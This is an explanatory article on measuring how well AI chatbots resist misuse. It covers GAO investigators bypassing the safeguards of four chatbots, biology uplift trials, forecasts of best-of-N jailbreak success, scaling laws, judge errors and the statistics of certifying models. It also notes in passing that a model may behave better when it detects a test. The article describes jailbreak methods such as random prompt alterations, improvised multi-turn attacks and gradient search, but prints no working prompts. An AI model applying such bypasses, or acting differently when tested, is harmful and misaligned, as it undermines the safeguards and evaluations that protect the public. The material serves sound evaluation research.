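The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four gave its investigators information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, two for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered every platform's safeguards and bypassed them with common techniques.

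*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that investigators first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These failed on all four platforms, so a static test made of them would have given every platform a perfect score. The investigators then improvised, basing each message on the previous answer. They posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, so the improvisation did not require rare skill.

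The result also depends on whether a tester scores each answer or the whole conversation. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policies. That is a failure rate of 0.9% per answer, yet GAO counted the test as a success for the attacker. An attacker can assemble a plan from many answers that each look acceptable.

GAO went further than most red teams in checking whether the answers were useful. Its investigators consulted experts, visited suggested locations and looked into whether they could buy the materials, although they could not safely verify every step. The results are of little use for ranking the platforms, though, because GAO ran only one test per platform, split the platforms between two scenarios and did not reveal which result belonged to which company. All four tests also succeeded, so there are no differences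 in outcome for an inexpensive metric to predict.

### Do knowledge benchmarks predict real help?

GAO had no comparison group. It acknowledges that the information wasn't new, and credits the platforms with assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. To measure how much a model adds, researchers need a randomised trial in which one group has the model and the internet and another has only the internet. The result is often a ratio called uplift:

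uplift = success with the model / success without it.

Such trials take weeks and many volunteers. The cheap alternative is a question-and-answer benchmark of hazardous knowledge, such as WMDP-Bio, which a model can complete in minutes. By 2025, models were scoring very well on harder tests of this kind. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which asks about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

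*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether novices with a model would do well in a laboratory, as those scores might suggest. Its 153 participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Of the novices with a model, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The group with a model did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

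The benchmarks did not predict this result, but the trial also had a floor effect, with only four of 77 people succeeding in one group and five of 76 in the other. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated an uplift of about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from slight harm to substantial help.

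Results on written tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert results. Benchmarks correctly suggested that models would help, which is unsurprising because the human study also consisted of questions. But the models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help, so a benchmark score may overestimate what an inexperienced person gets out of a model.

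Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes a smaller trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, which gives uplifts of about 1.7 and 2.5. This trial reports separate figures for two models, whereas the other two trials report their main results for several models together. But two models are too few to show how well a benchmark predicts uplift, because the rank correlation between benchmark score and uplift must be 1 or −1 if the models differ on both.

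These trials are too few to show whether a knowledge benchmark predicts uplift. The laboratory trial does show that a model can beat experts on questions without making novices competent at the bench. It seems safer to infer that a model with very low scores would give little help, but none of these trials tested this because all of them used strong models. The laboratory result also may not hold for the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the ones those novices used.

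## Can a few attempts forecast the result of thousands?

Every metric so far replaces the attack with something quicker. Testers can also save effort by running the real attack with a small budget, say 100 attempts per request, and extrapolating to the 10,000 that a determined attacker might make. This takes more effort than sending plain requests, but the small test uses the same attack, requests and judge as the full one.

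### Why the average success rate misleads

The obvious forecast puts the average success rate per attempt into the formula for independent attempts. This overestimates the result when requests differ in difficulty. The table shows the size of the overestimate for an invented set of requests whose success probabilities follow a Beta(0.5, 50) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has an average of about 1%.

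| Attempts per request | Forecast from the average rate | Requests actually broken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

Attacks succeed early on the easy requests, which contribute most of the average. The remaining requests have success probabilities far below 1%, so further attempts yield fewer and fewer successes.

Using each request's own success rate has the opposite fault. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, its estimated success probability is zero, so the forecast stays at zero for any number of attempts.

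### From varying difficulty to a power law

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution to get a better forecast. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Under a Beta(α, β) distribution, the density of p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

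Multiplying this by (1 − p)^N just adds N to the second exponent. The average over all requests is therefore

unbroken share = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. As N grows, Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N) approaches N^(−α), which leaves a power law:

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

Informally, most requests that remain unbroken after N attempts have a success probability below about 1/N. Near zero, the share of requests with a probability below x is proportional to x^α, so the unbroken share is proportional to (1/N)^α. With α = 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of about 3.2.

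A tester who has made n attempts per request can estimate α from the number of successes on each one, and then forecast

unbroken share after N = unbroken share after n × (n / N)^α.

In the invented example, 57.6% of requests survive 100 attempts, so the forecast is that 5.8% will survive 10,000. This is slightly below the true figure of 7.0% because 100 is not much larger than β = 50. Feng and colleagues give a correction for such cases.

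### How accurate have the forecasts been?

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* popularized forecasting an attack's success rate from fewer attempts in December 2024. Its attack makes small random changes to a harmful request until the model complies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 41% of 159 requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts forecast the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that eventually complied with most requests.

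That study fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the success rates at successive budgets. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that those rates are not independent, because they come from the same attempts, and that some are noisier than others. The slope may also differ between small and large budgets. In their tests, such lines sometimes forecast success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and made more attempts on the requests with the fewest successes. This gave the most accurate forecasts on a set of harmful requests and on mathematics and programming problems, all with 10,000 recorded attempts per item.

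Feng and colleagues also fitted the counts. They ran three attacks on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and scored the answers with two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of 6. The method that uses each request's own rate had an average error of 12.04 points. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 as the average error of Feng and colleagues' forecasts, but the twelve errors in its main results average 1.66.

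These errors look small partly because many success rates were close to 100%. In one case the forecast was 99.71% and the true rate was 99.97%. The gap was only 0.26 points, but the forecast share of unbroken requests was about ten times the true share. Of the twelve forecasts, two were too high, one was exact and nine were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

Even an imperfect forecast can correct a misleading comparison between attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than an attack using a trained prompt generator, but overtook it at about 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the success rates were 93% for random changes and 75% for the prompt generator, according to one judge. A tester who compared only first-attempt success would have chosen the attack that was weaker over many attempts. The study covered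 only two target models, so it can't show how well such forecasts rank models.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Attackers may also send many different prompts, and developers want to know how dangerous the worst of them will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's probability of producing a particular harmful output, even when that probability is tiny. They then fit a line to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test and extend it to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

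Their method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst prompt has a probability of 10^(−8) in a set of 100 and 10^(−4) in a set of 1,000, the exponent has halved. The forecast is then 10^(−2) for 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1) for 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no harmful output.

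Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

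Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because it can be computed from the model's output probabilities without sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. In three of four cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt's success probability would exceed 50%. That is accurate enough to give a developer early warning, but too rough for a release threshold such as 5%.

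### Is there really a power law?

For a single request with a fixed success probability, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially as N grows. A power law appears only in the average over many requests, and only if enough of them are very hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) makes this argument and gives Llama 3 8B as an example of a model whose average does not follow a power law.

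*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found another case where the Beta model fails. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100. The study had to add a separate group of requests with a success probability of exactly zero. That assumption greatly affects forecasts for thousands of attempts, but 100 attempts are too few to test it. A request with a success probability of 0.01% has a 99% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, so it would usually look impossible, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000.

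Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. In this model, two barriers stand between a request and a harmful answer. One has a fixed height a for each request. The other has a height h that changes with each random alteration of the prompt. At temperature T, the setting for how randomly a model picks its words, an attempt succeeds with probability

p = e^(−a − h/T).

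The fixed heights follow a bell curve across requests. The changing heights follow an exponential distribution whose average varies by request. Five numbers describe a model: the average and spread of each kind of difficulty, and the correlation between them. Averaged over alterations, a request's success probability is roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale.

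With the values fitted to Qwen2.5 7B, Biroli's formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. A tenfold increase in attempts would therefore cut the unbroken share about 3-fold at 100 attempts and more than 30-fold at 10,000. In the measurements on a smaller Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred.

Biroli fitted the log-normal and Beta models to results from up to 100 alterations per request and compared their forecasts with results from 10,000. On two Qwen models, the log-normal forecast of the unbroken share was typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta forecast by a factor of 1.7 to 2. If the true share were 5%, errors of that size could produce a log-normal forecast of about 6% and a Beta forecast of up to 10%. A fixed exponent leaves too many requests unbroken, which could also explain why the earlier power-law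 forecasts of attack success were mostly too low.

The comparison is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about whether forecasting saves effort. Biroli sampled 300 answers for each of the 100 alterations, so the fit used 30,000 answers per request to forecast the result of 10,000 attempts. The 10,000-attempt tests also covered only two small open models, and the attack added random noise to the models' internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the prompt's text. The general structure held in a smaller test that did change the text.

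Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a different account of why the curve steepens. They report that the unbroken share follows a power law when the attacker repeats plain requests, but that adding a strong adversarial prompt can introduce an exponential term:

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The exponential term appears when even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success on every attempt. Llama 3.2 3B showed this faster decline under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law.

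Biroli attributes the exponential part of the curve to the limited size of test sets. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly every request, the curve depends on the single hardest one, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. In random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential part began later as the subsets grew, as expected under this explanation. A steep decline on a few hundred requests is therefore weak evidence about harder requests outside the set. There could still be a real minimum chance of success under a stronger attack.

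### Attack risk against computing spent

Counting attempts treats a quick template and a long search as equal. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead plot the share of requests broken against the computing spent, measured in arithmetic operations. One pass through a model takes roughly

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

operations. They add up the passes through the target, the judge and any attacking model, and call the result a risk-compute curve. A summary figure is the computing needed to break half the requests.

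One study tested ten models with three attacks: fixed templates, rewriting by a second model, and gradient search. Between the 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the computation needed to succeed on half the requests rose 20-fold for gradient search but only 2.8-fold for templates. Some of this increase is automatic, because a larger model needs more operations for every token. Success rates after ten steps avoid this problem, and they also fell more for gradient search (from 99% to 73%) than for templates (from 99% to 94%).

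More safety training did not always make models harder to break. These are the results for Tulu 3, an 8 billion parameter model with public copies from each stage of training:

| Training stage | Gradient search, success | Rewriting, success | Templates, success | Trillion operations for templates to break half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| Training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52.4 |
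| Training on preferred answers | 52% | 75% | 67% | 40.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% | 25.7 |

The model was hardest to break after the first stage of further training, although developers normally release the last version. The four versions ranked in the same order under all three attacks, so the quick template attack would have predicted the ranking under gradient search.

A forecast from a few attempts would have failed for Qwen3 4B. Reinforcement learning for safety slightly reduced the success rate of template attacks, from 86% to 83%, but raised that of gradient search from 36% to 67%. Under rewriting attacks, the original model was more resistant at small budgets, but the safety-trained model was more resistant at larger ones. A tester with a small budget would therefore have preferred the wrong model for resisting a persistent attacker.

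Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed at most ten queries per request and did not extrapolate their curves. One result suggests that extrapolating would be risky. When they optimised attack prompts on one small model and used them on another, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%. A power law fitted to the early rise would have forecast that attacks would eventually succeed on nearly every request. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead fits success rate against the amount of computation with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises and then flattens.

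Compute is also hard to use as a unit for closed models, because outsiders don't know how many operations each answer takes. *Fair ASR* (2026) makes this objection, adds that a single total hides different practical limits, and proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target. For models with a public price, testers could also use dollar costs, which Timm and colleagues estimate. Whichever unit a tester uses, the forecast applies only to the kind of attack that produced the data.

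### New strategies and judge errors

Kazdan and colleagues state as their main assumption that each attempt is independent and has a fixed chance of success. This excludes attackers who learn from the model's replies. Jones and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the model.

A forecast can become useless when attackers change strategy, even if it was accurate for the original strategy. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, random changes to the prompt took about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when combined with a second known technique. Attackers can also switch to a better model. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* compared more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that more capable models were better attackers, so a forecast based on today's attacking model may underestimate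 the success rate of later ones.

The judge's false positives, which add up over many attempts, also distort the curve. With a false positive rate of ε and independent errors,

measured unbroken share = true unbroken share × (1 − ε)^N.

In the invented Beta example with ε = 0.1%, the measured share is 52% after 100 attempts, while the true share is 58%. After 10,000 attempts, the measured share is practically zero, while the true share is 7%. The extra factor is exponential, so a judge's mistakes can produce the same kind of curve that Halder and colleagues attribute to a strong attack.

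In Biroli's data, the main judge flagged 4.4% of answers, but a human audit found that only 14% of the flagged answers were harmful. The judge therefore falsely flagged nearly 4% of all answers. If those errors were spread evenly across requests, they would be enough to mark about 98% of requests as broken within 100 attempts. The HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of answers, and 79% of those were harmful. Even at that rate, each request would get about six false flags over 10,000 attempts. The log-normal model also forecast the HarmBench classifier's results better than the Beta model did, but both models may partly be forecasting the classifier's mistakes.

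Human review can introduce the opposite error and understate an attack's success. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* usually stopped attacking a request at the first flagged answer. If a reviewer later judged that flag a false alarm, the request counted as unbroken, although further attempts might have succeeded. This flattened the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large budgets, so the attack appeared to have reached a limit. Continuing the attack after a false alarm would avoid this.

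## When is a cheap metric good enough?

Whether a metric is good enough depends on the decision it will be used for. A metric that can tell which of two copies of a model is safer may be useless for showing that either copy is safe. Some wrong decisions also do far more harm than others.

| Use | What the metric must get right | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between training checkpoints | The order of copies of one model | A somewhat weaker checkpoint, which later tests may catch |
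| Spotting a regression | Whether a new version is worse than the last | An unnecessary investigation, or a fault that reaches users |
| Deciding which models get the costly test | Which side of a threshold each model is on | A wasted test, or a dangerous model that nobody attacks |
| Comparing products | The order of models from different developers | A buyer chooses the weaker product |
| Certifying a model as safe | The level of risk, or an upper bound on it | Harm to the public |

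### Checkpoints and regressions

Cheap metrics have been most reliable for comparing versions of the same model. In Beyer and colleagues' study, results on plain requests broadly tracked the attack results during circuit breaker training. A cheap metric can still mislead, as one might have for Qwen3 4B. Safety training made that model slightly harder to break with templates but much easier to break with gradient search. A team can tolerate an occasional mistake of this kind if it attacks the checkpoint it finally chooses.

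Picking the best of many scores adds another error. If ten checkpoints each answer 1% of plain harmful requests, each has a 5% chance of answering none in a test of 300, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. That checkpoint is no safer than the others. Testing it on 300 new requests would probably find at least one that it answers, and would take another five minutes of chip time.

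A regression test compares a new version of a model with the previous one, so its metric doesn't need to work across developers. It also works well with scores near zero, because it can still show when a model that refused everything gets worse, even though that model's score had no room to improve.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of a fault that a test of the finished product alone would have missed. In late October, OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation several versions of the model, including one without the separate filters that screen biological requests. Without those filters, earlier OpenAI models had refused requests for help with evading screening, but the new one rarely did. The versions with all their production filters refused throughout. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings within four days, and OpenAI then supplied a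 version that refused every request.

A drop in a safety score can come partly from grading errors. When the faster version of GPT-5.2 scored below its predecessor on a safety test, OpenAI found that the grader had caused some of the errors and that the rest seemed to reflect a real regression on illicit requests. A model can also get worse on single requests without getting worse in longer conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations.

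Small regressions take many prompts to detect. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, gives only a 23% chance. Testing both models on the same prompts should reduce the number needed if the models fail on many of the same ones.

### Deciding which models to attack

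A developer with 100 versions of a model might use a low-compute test to decide which to attack. If ten are dangerous, and the test flags nine of them along with 20 of the 90 safe ones, the developer attacks 29 versions instead of 100 and misses one dangerous version. Beyer and colleagues' attacks would take six days per version on one chip, so this saves about fourteen months of chip time. Using the test is worthwhile only if that saving outweighs the harm of missing a dangerous version.

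A miss can have much more serious consequences. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one jailbreak technique for Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Anthropic brought the model back with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is itself a cheap metric because it covers only one known technique.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that a shared minimum standard could help governments focus limited testing budgets on the models and domains that most need scrutiny. A costly attack is more likely to change a decision about a model that passed the cheap test than about one that failed it. If a model failed, its developer already knows it needs fixing, and a long attack would mostly confirm that.

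It would therefore make sense to attack every version the developer might release, plus a random sample of the others. The random sample would show how often the metric misses a dangerous version, while attacking only the versions it flags would not.

It is difficult to show that a cheap test rarely misses dangerous models. To establish with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of them, a study would need to test 29 dangerous models and the test would have to flag them all. Those models would also have to be unrelated, and the 33 in Beyer and colleagues' study came from only six families. For some pairs of models, no cut-off would separate the dangerous one from the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one of FAR.AI's 360 plain requests, but FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked only on Gemini.

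### Comparing products

Buyers need to rank models from different developers, and the evidence conflicts on whether testing with plain requests is enough to do so. The rank correlation between models' results on plain requests and their results under attack was 0.94 in Beyer and colleagues' study and 0.30 in Tong and colleagues' study of newer models.

Buyers also need results from the same test under the same conditions, which developers' own documents rarely provide. Ulurmak and Kurban audited public evidence on ten frontier models and found no broad safety protocol that developers had applied consistently to all of them. The number of attempts allowed, the judges and the assumptions about the attacker all varied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says its scores are generally not comparable with those in OpenAI's earlier cards, because the company changes its policies, graders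 and datasets over time.

A comparison with older models can also be unfair if the older models determined which prompts are in the test. OpenAI's static jailbreak set consists of prompts that attacking models wrote to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower for this reason. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of a large pool of jailbreaks, independently of each other. On a test of the prompts that broke the older model, the older model fails every time and the newer one fails 10% of the time.

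OpenAI also announced that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built that set in the same way, some of the improvement comes from the choice of prompts.

Independent testers can avoid this problem by writing their own tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it has run its jailbreak attacks for chemical and biological weapons on 54 models. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol, and Sol ahead of Gemini 4 Neon, on both the chemical and biological tests. In the biological test, attempts succeed 2.9% of the time against Astra, 3.3% against Sol and 6.2% against Neon. The gap between Astra and Sol gives a buyer little reason to choose one over the other, since reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take more than 20,000 independent attempts per model.

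A fair comparison should also measure usefulness. Maple and colleagues note that a developer can train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless prompts, and that a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

### What does a clean result prove?

Ranking well is not enough for certification, because the developer has to show that failures are rare in absolute terms. If a model's true failure rate is p, it passes all n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the usual upper bound with 95% confidence:

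upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 prompts the bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. For 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%.

The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. In an extreme case Kaur gives, a model fails only on requests that are very rare in the test but make up nearly all real use, so it would probably pass the test and then fail almost constantly. To gauge this risk, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages. The prompts in the sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages, so the sets don't represent ordinary use. They may still represent attackers' prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public sample of those.

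An upper bound also doesn't tell us how much a clean result should change our minds. For that, we need to compare two possibilities. If the model is unsafe, each trial produces a failure with probability q1, so all n trials pass with probability (1 − q1)^n. If it is safe, each trial produces a failure with the smaller probability q0, and all n pass with probability (1 − q0)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

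Λ = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n.

By Bayes' rule,

odds that the model is unsafe after the test = odds before the test × Λ.

The closer Λ is to 1, the less we learn from a clean result. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 after 520 clean prompts. Someone who initially put the chance that the model is unsafe at 50% should lower it only to about 44%.

By contrast, an attack campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones has a Λ of about 0.11. One failure to break a model lowers the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to 10%. The same drop would take about 4,400 clean prompts, since each multiplies the odds by only 0.9995. A test that separates safe from unsafe models well can therefore give more evidence than a much longer one that doesn't.

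For a campaign like this, n is the number of campaigns, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need someone who hadn't seen the first to start afresh. Kaur thinks evaluators who misuse the formula in their own favour will most likely do it by using the number of messages as n.

Evaluators also need evidence for both probabilities. They can estimate q1 by running the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model they know to be safe.

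### How many prompts are enough?

The standard of proof should depend on the cost of missing a danger. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. A clean test must therefore achieve

Λ ≤ 1 / (L × odds before the test).

If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, Λ must be 0.01 or less. A developer with good reason to put the chance of danger at only 10% could accept a Λ of up to 0.09.

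Kaur calculates how many clean prompts two standards require when a safe model has half the failure rate of an unsafe one:

| Standard | Unsafe model fails on 1% | Unsafe model fails on 0.1% | Unsafe model fails on 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The number of prompts a test needs depends more on how rare the harm is than on how bad a miss would be. If the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, and a miss goes from being 100 times as bad as a delay to 10,000 times as bad, the test needs only twice as many prompts. If the harm becomes ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many. When an unsafe model fails on fewer than about 0.0014% of prompts, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur argues that for harms that rare,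 the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Nobody has established which harms, if any, are that rare.

Kaur assumes these failure rates rather than measuring them for a particular model, because developers have published few good estimates. The calculations also treat trials as independent. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur recommends modelling the clusters directly for an exact figure. A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better because of it.

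### Why a failure can count for more than a pass

A confirmed harmful answer shows that the model can produce one, even if nobody has validated the test. If checking leaves a 1% chance of a false alarm, a model that can produce the answer is up to 100 times as likely to have a confirmed failure as one that can't. But a pass predicts resistance to attack only if earlier studies have shown that models with similar scores resist attacks. Similarly, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, meeting FAR.AI's minimum standard doesn't certify a model as secure, but a model that falls short is open to techniques that competing models already withstand.

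This asymmetry applies to whether a model can fail, and may reverse when the question is how often it fails. With 520 prompts, a failure rate of 1% should produce about five failures, and a rate of 0.5% about three. Seeing only one failure therefore favours the lower rate by about seven to one, and seeing none favours it by about 14 to one. But if the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, seeing one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while seeing none reduces them by less than 3%.

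One rude reply in 520 may be a good result for a chatbot, but even one confirmed answer that would help someone build a weapon is a reason to stop and investigate.

### Running both tests on one model

A tester can also combine the two tests. The cheap metric covers every request, the costly test covers a random subset, and the subset provides a correction:

corrected rate = costly rate in subset + b × (cheap rate overall − cheap rate in subset).

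Here b is the slope of the line that best predicts the attack results from the cheap metric within the subset. Survey statisticians call the formula a regression estimator.

For example, suppose an automated judge flags 20% of 3,000 answers as harmful. People read a random 300 of the 3,000 and find that 15% are harmful. The judge had flagged 22% of those 300, so the sample appears to contain slightly too many harmful answers. If b, the weight given to the difference between the judge's two rates, is 0.6, the corrected rate is 15% + 0.6 × (20% − 22%), or 13.8%.

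A poor cheap metric makes this estimate less precise but adds almost no bias, because people read a random subset of the answers. If they read only the answers the judge flagged, they would learn nothing about the harmful answers it missed.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the cheap and costly results from one request to the next. If σ² is the variance of the costly results, N is the number of requests in the cheap test and n is the number in the costly test, then for large samples

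variance of the corrected rate ≈ σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N].

When N is much larger than n, the second term hardly matters. With ρ = 0.9, the first term is 19% of σ²/n, the variance of the costly test alone, so about a fifth as many costly runs would give the same precision.

If the correlation ρ between the metric and the attack results were 0.9, a tester could match the precision of Beyer and colleagues' six-day attack on 300 requests in about a day and a half, using 30,000 plain requests and 58 attacks. With only 600 plain requests, the tester would need 96 attacks.

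A correlation across models doesn't supply the value of ρ. Beyer and colleagues' 0.94 compares the overall scores of different models, while ρ compares individual requests to one model. When both tests give yes-or-no results, ρ also has a ceiling. If the cheap test succeeds on a share a of requests and the costly test succeeds on a larger share c, ρ can't exceed

√[a(1 − c) / (c(1 − a))].

If a model answers 1% of plain requests and its safeguards fail on 60% of requests under attack, ρ can be at most 0.08. Even at that maximum, using plain requests would reduce the number of attacks needed by less than 1%. Refusal rates could therefore be nearly useless in this design even if they ranked models almost perfectly. For ρ to reach 0.9, the cheap test would have to succeed on at least 55% of requests.

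The design works better for checking judges. Gao's figures for the HarmBench classifier imply a correlation of about 0.81 with human labels on single answers. If the classifier scored far more answers than people labeled, about a third of the usual number of human labels would be enough.

Combining the tests doesn't help much with rare harms. If all 58 attacks in the example failed, the upper bound on the success rate would still be about 5%.

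### Conditions for accepting a metric

Before relying on a cheap metric, a developer should have a validation study that matches how it will use the metric. The study should include models from similar families with similar defences, and it should test the metric's predictions on families left out of the fit. Attackers should adapt to each defence as well as try known attacks, and people should check a sample of the judge's decisions for every model. If the metric will be used to choose checkpoints, the study should measure the rate of misranked pairs; if it will be used to decide which models to attack, the rate of missed dangerous models; and if it will be used for certification, the error in the predicted attack success rate.

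Five changes should prompt a new check:

| Change | Why the old validation may fail | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model family | Separately trained models can have different weaknesses | Attack several models from the new family |
| New defence | It may block the cheap test's prompts and little else | Run adaptive attacks with and without the defence |
| Training on the benchmark | The score can improve more than general resistance does | Repeat both tests with prompts that the developer hasn't seen |
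| Scores near zero | Chance decides the order of the models | Add requests or use a harder cheap test, then validate it |
| Change of judge | Judges make different errors on different models | Rescore saved answers with both judges and have people label a sample |

A change of judge is the easiest to check because it requires no new attacks. A new defence takes the most work to check because a correlation between the metric and attack success measured before the defence was added doesn't show what the defence will do. Similarly, the correlation between extra heartbeats and death didn't show how drugs that suppressed those beats would affect survival.

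### What developers and evaluators do now

OpenAI's tests have moved closer to these conditions over the past year. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured resistance to prompt injection on part of the model's training data, and acknowledged that the results didn't show how the model would handle new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, half of the prompts in each static jailbreak test come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data, and the scores have 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI also runs adaptive attackers over several turns. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

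OpenAI has retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. In the newer test of indirect injections, the defence succeeded on an average of 96.23% of queries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold drop in failures. If each attack query had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 500 queries would still succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

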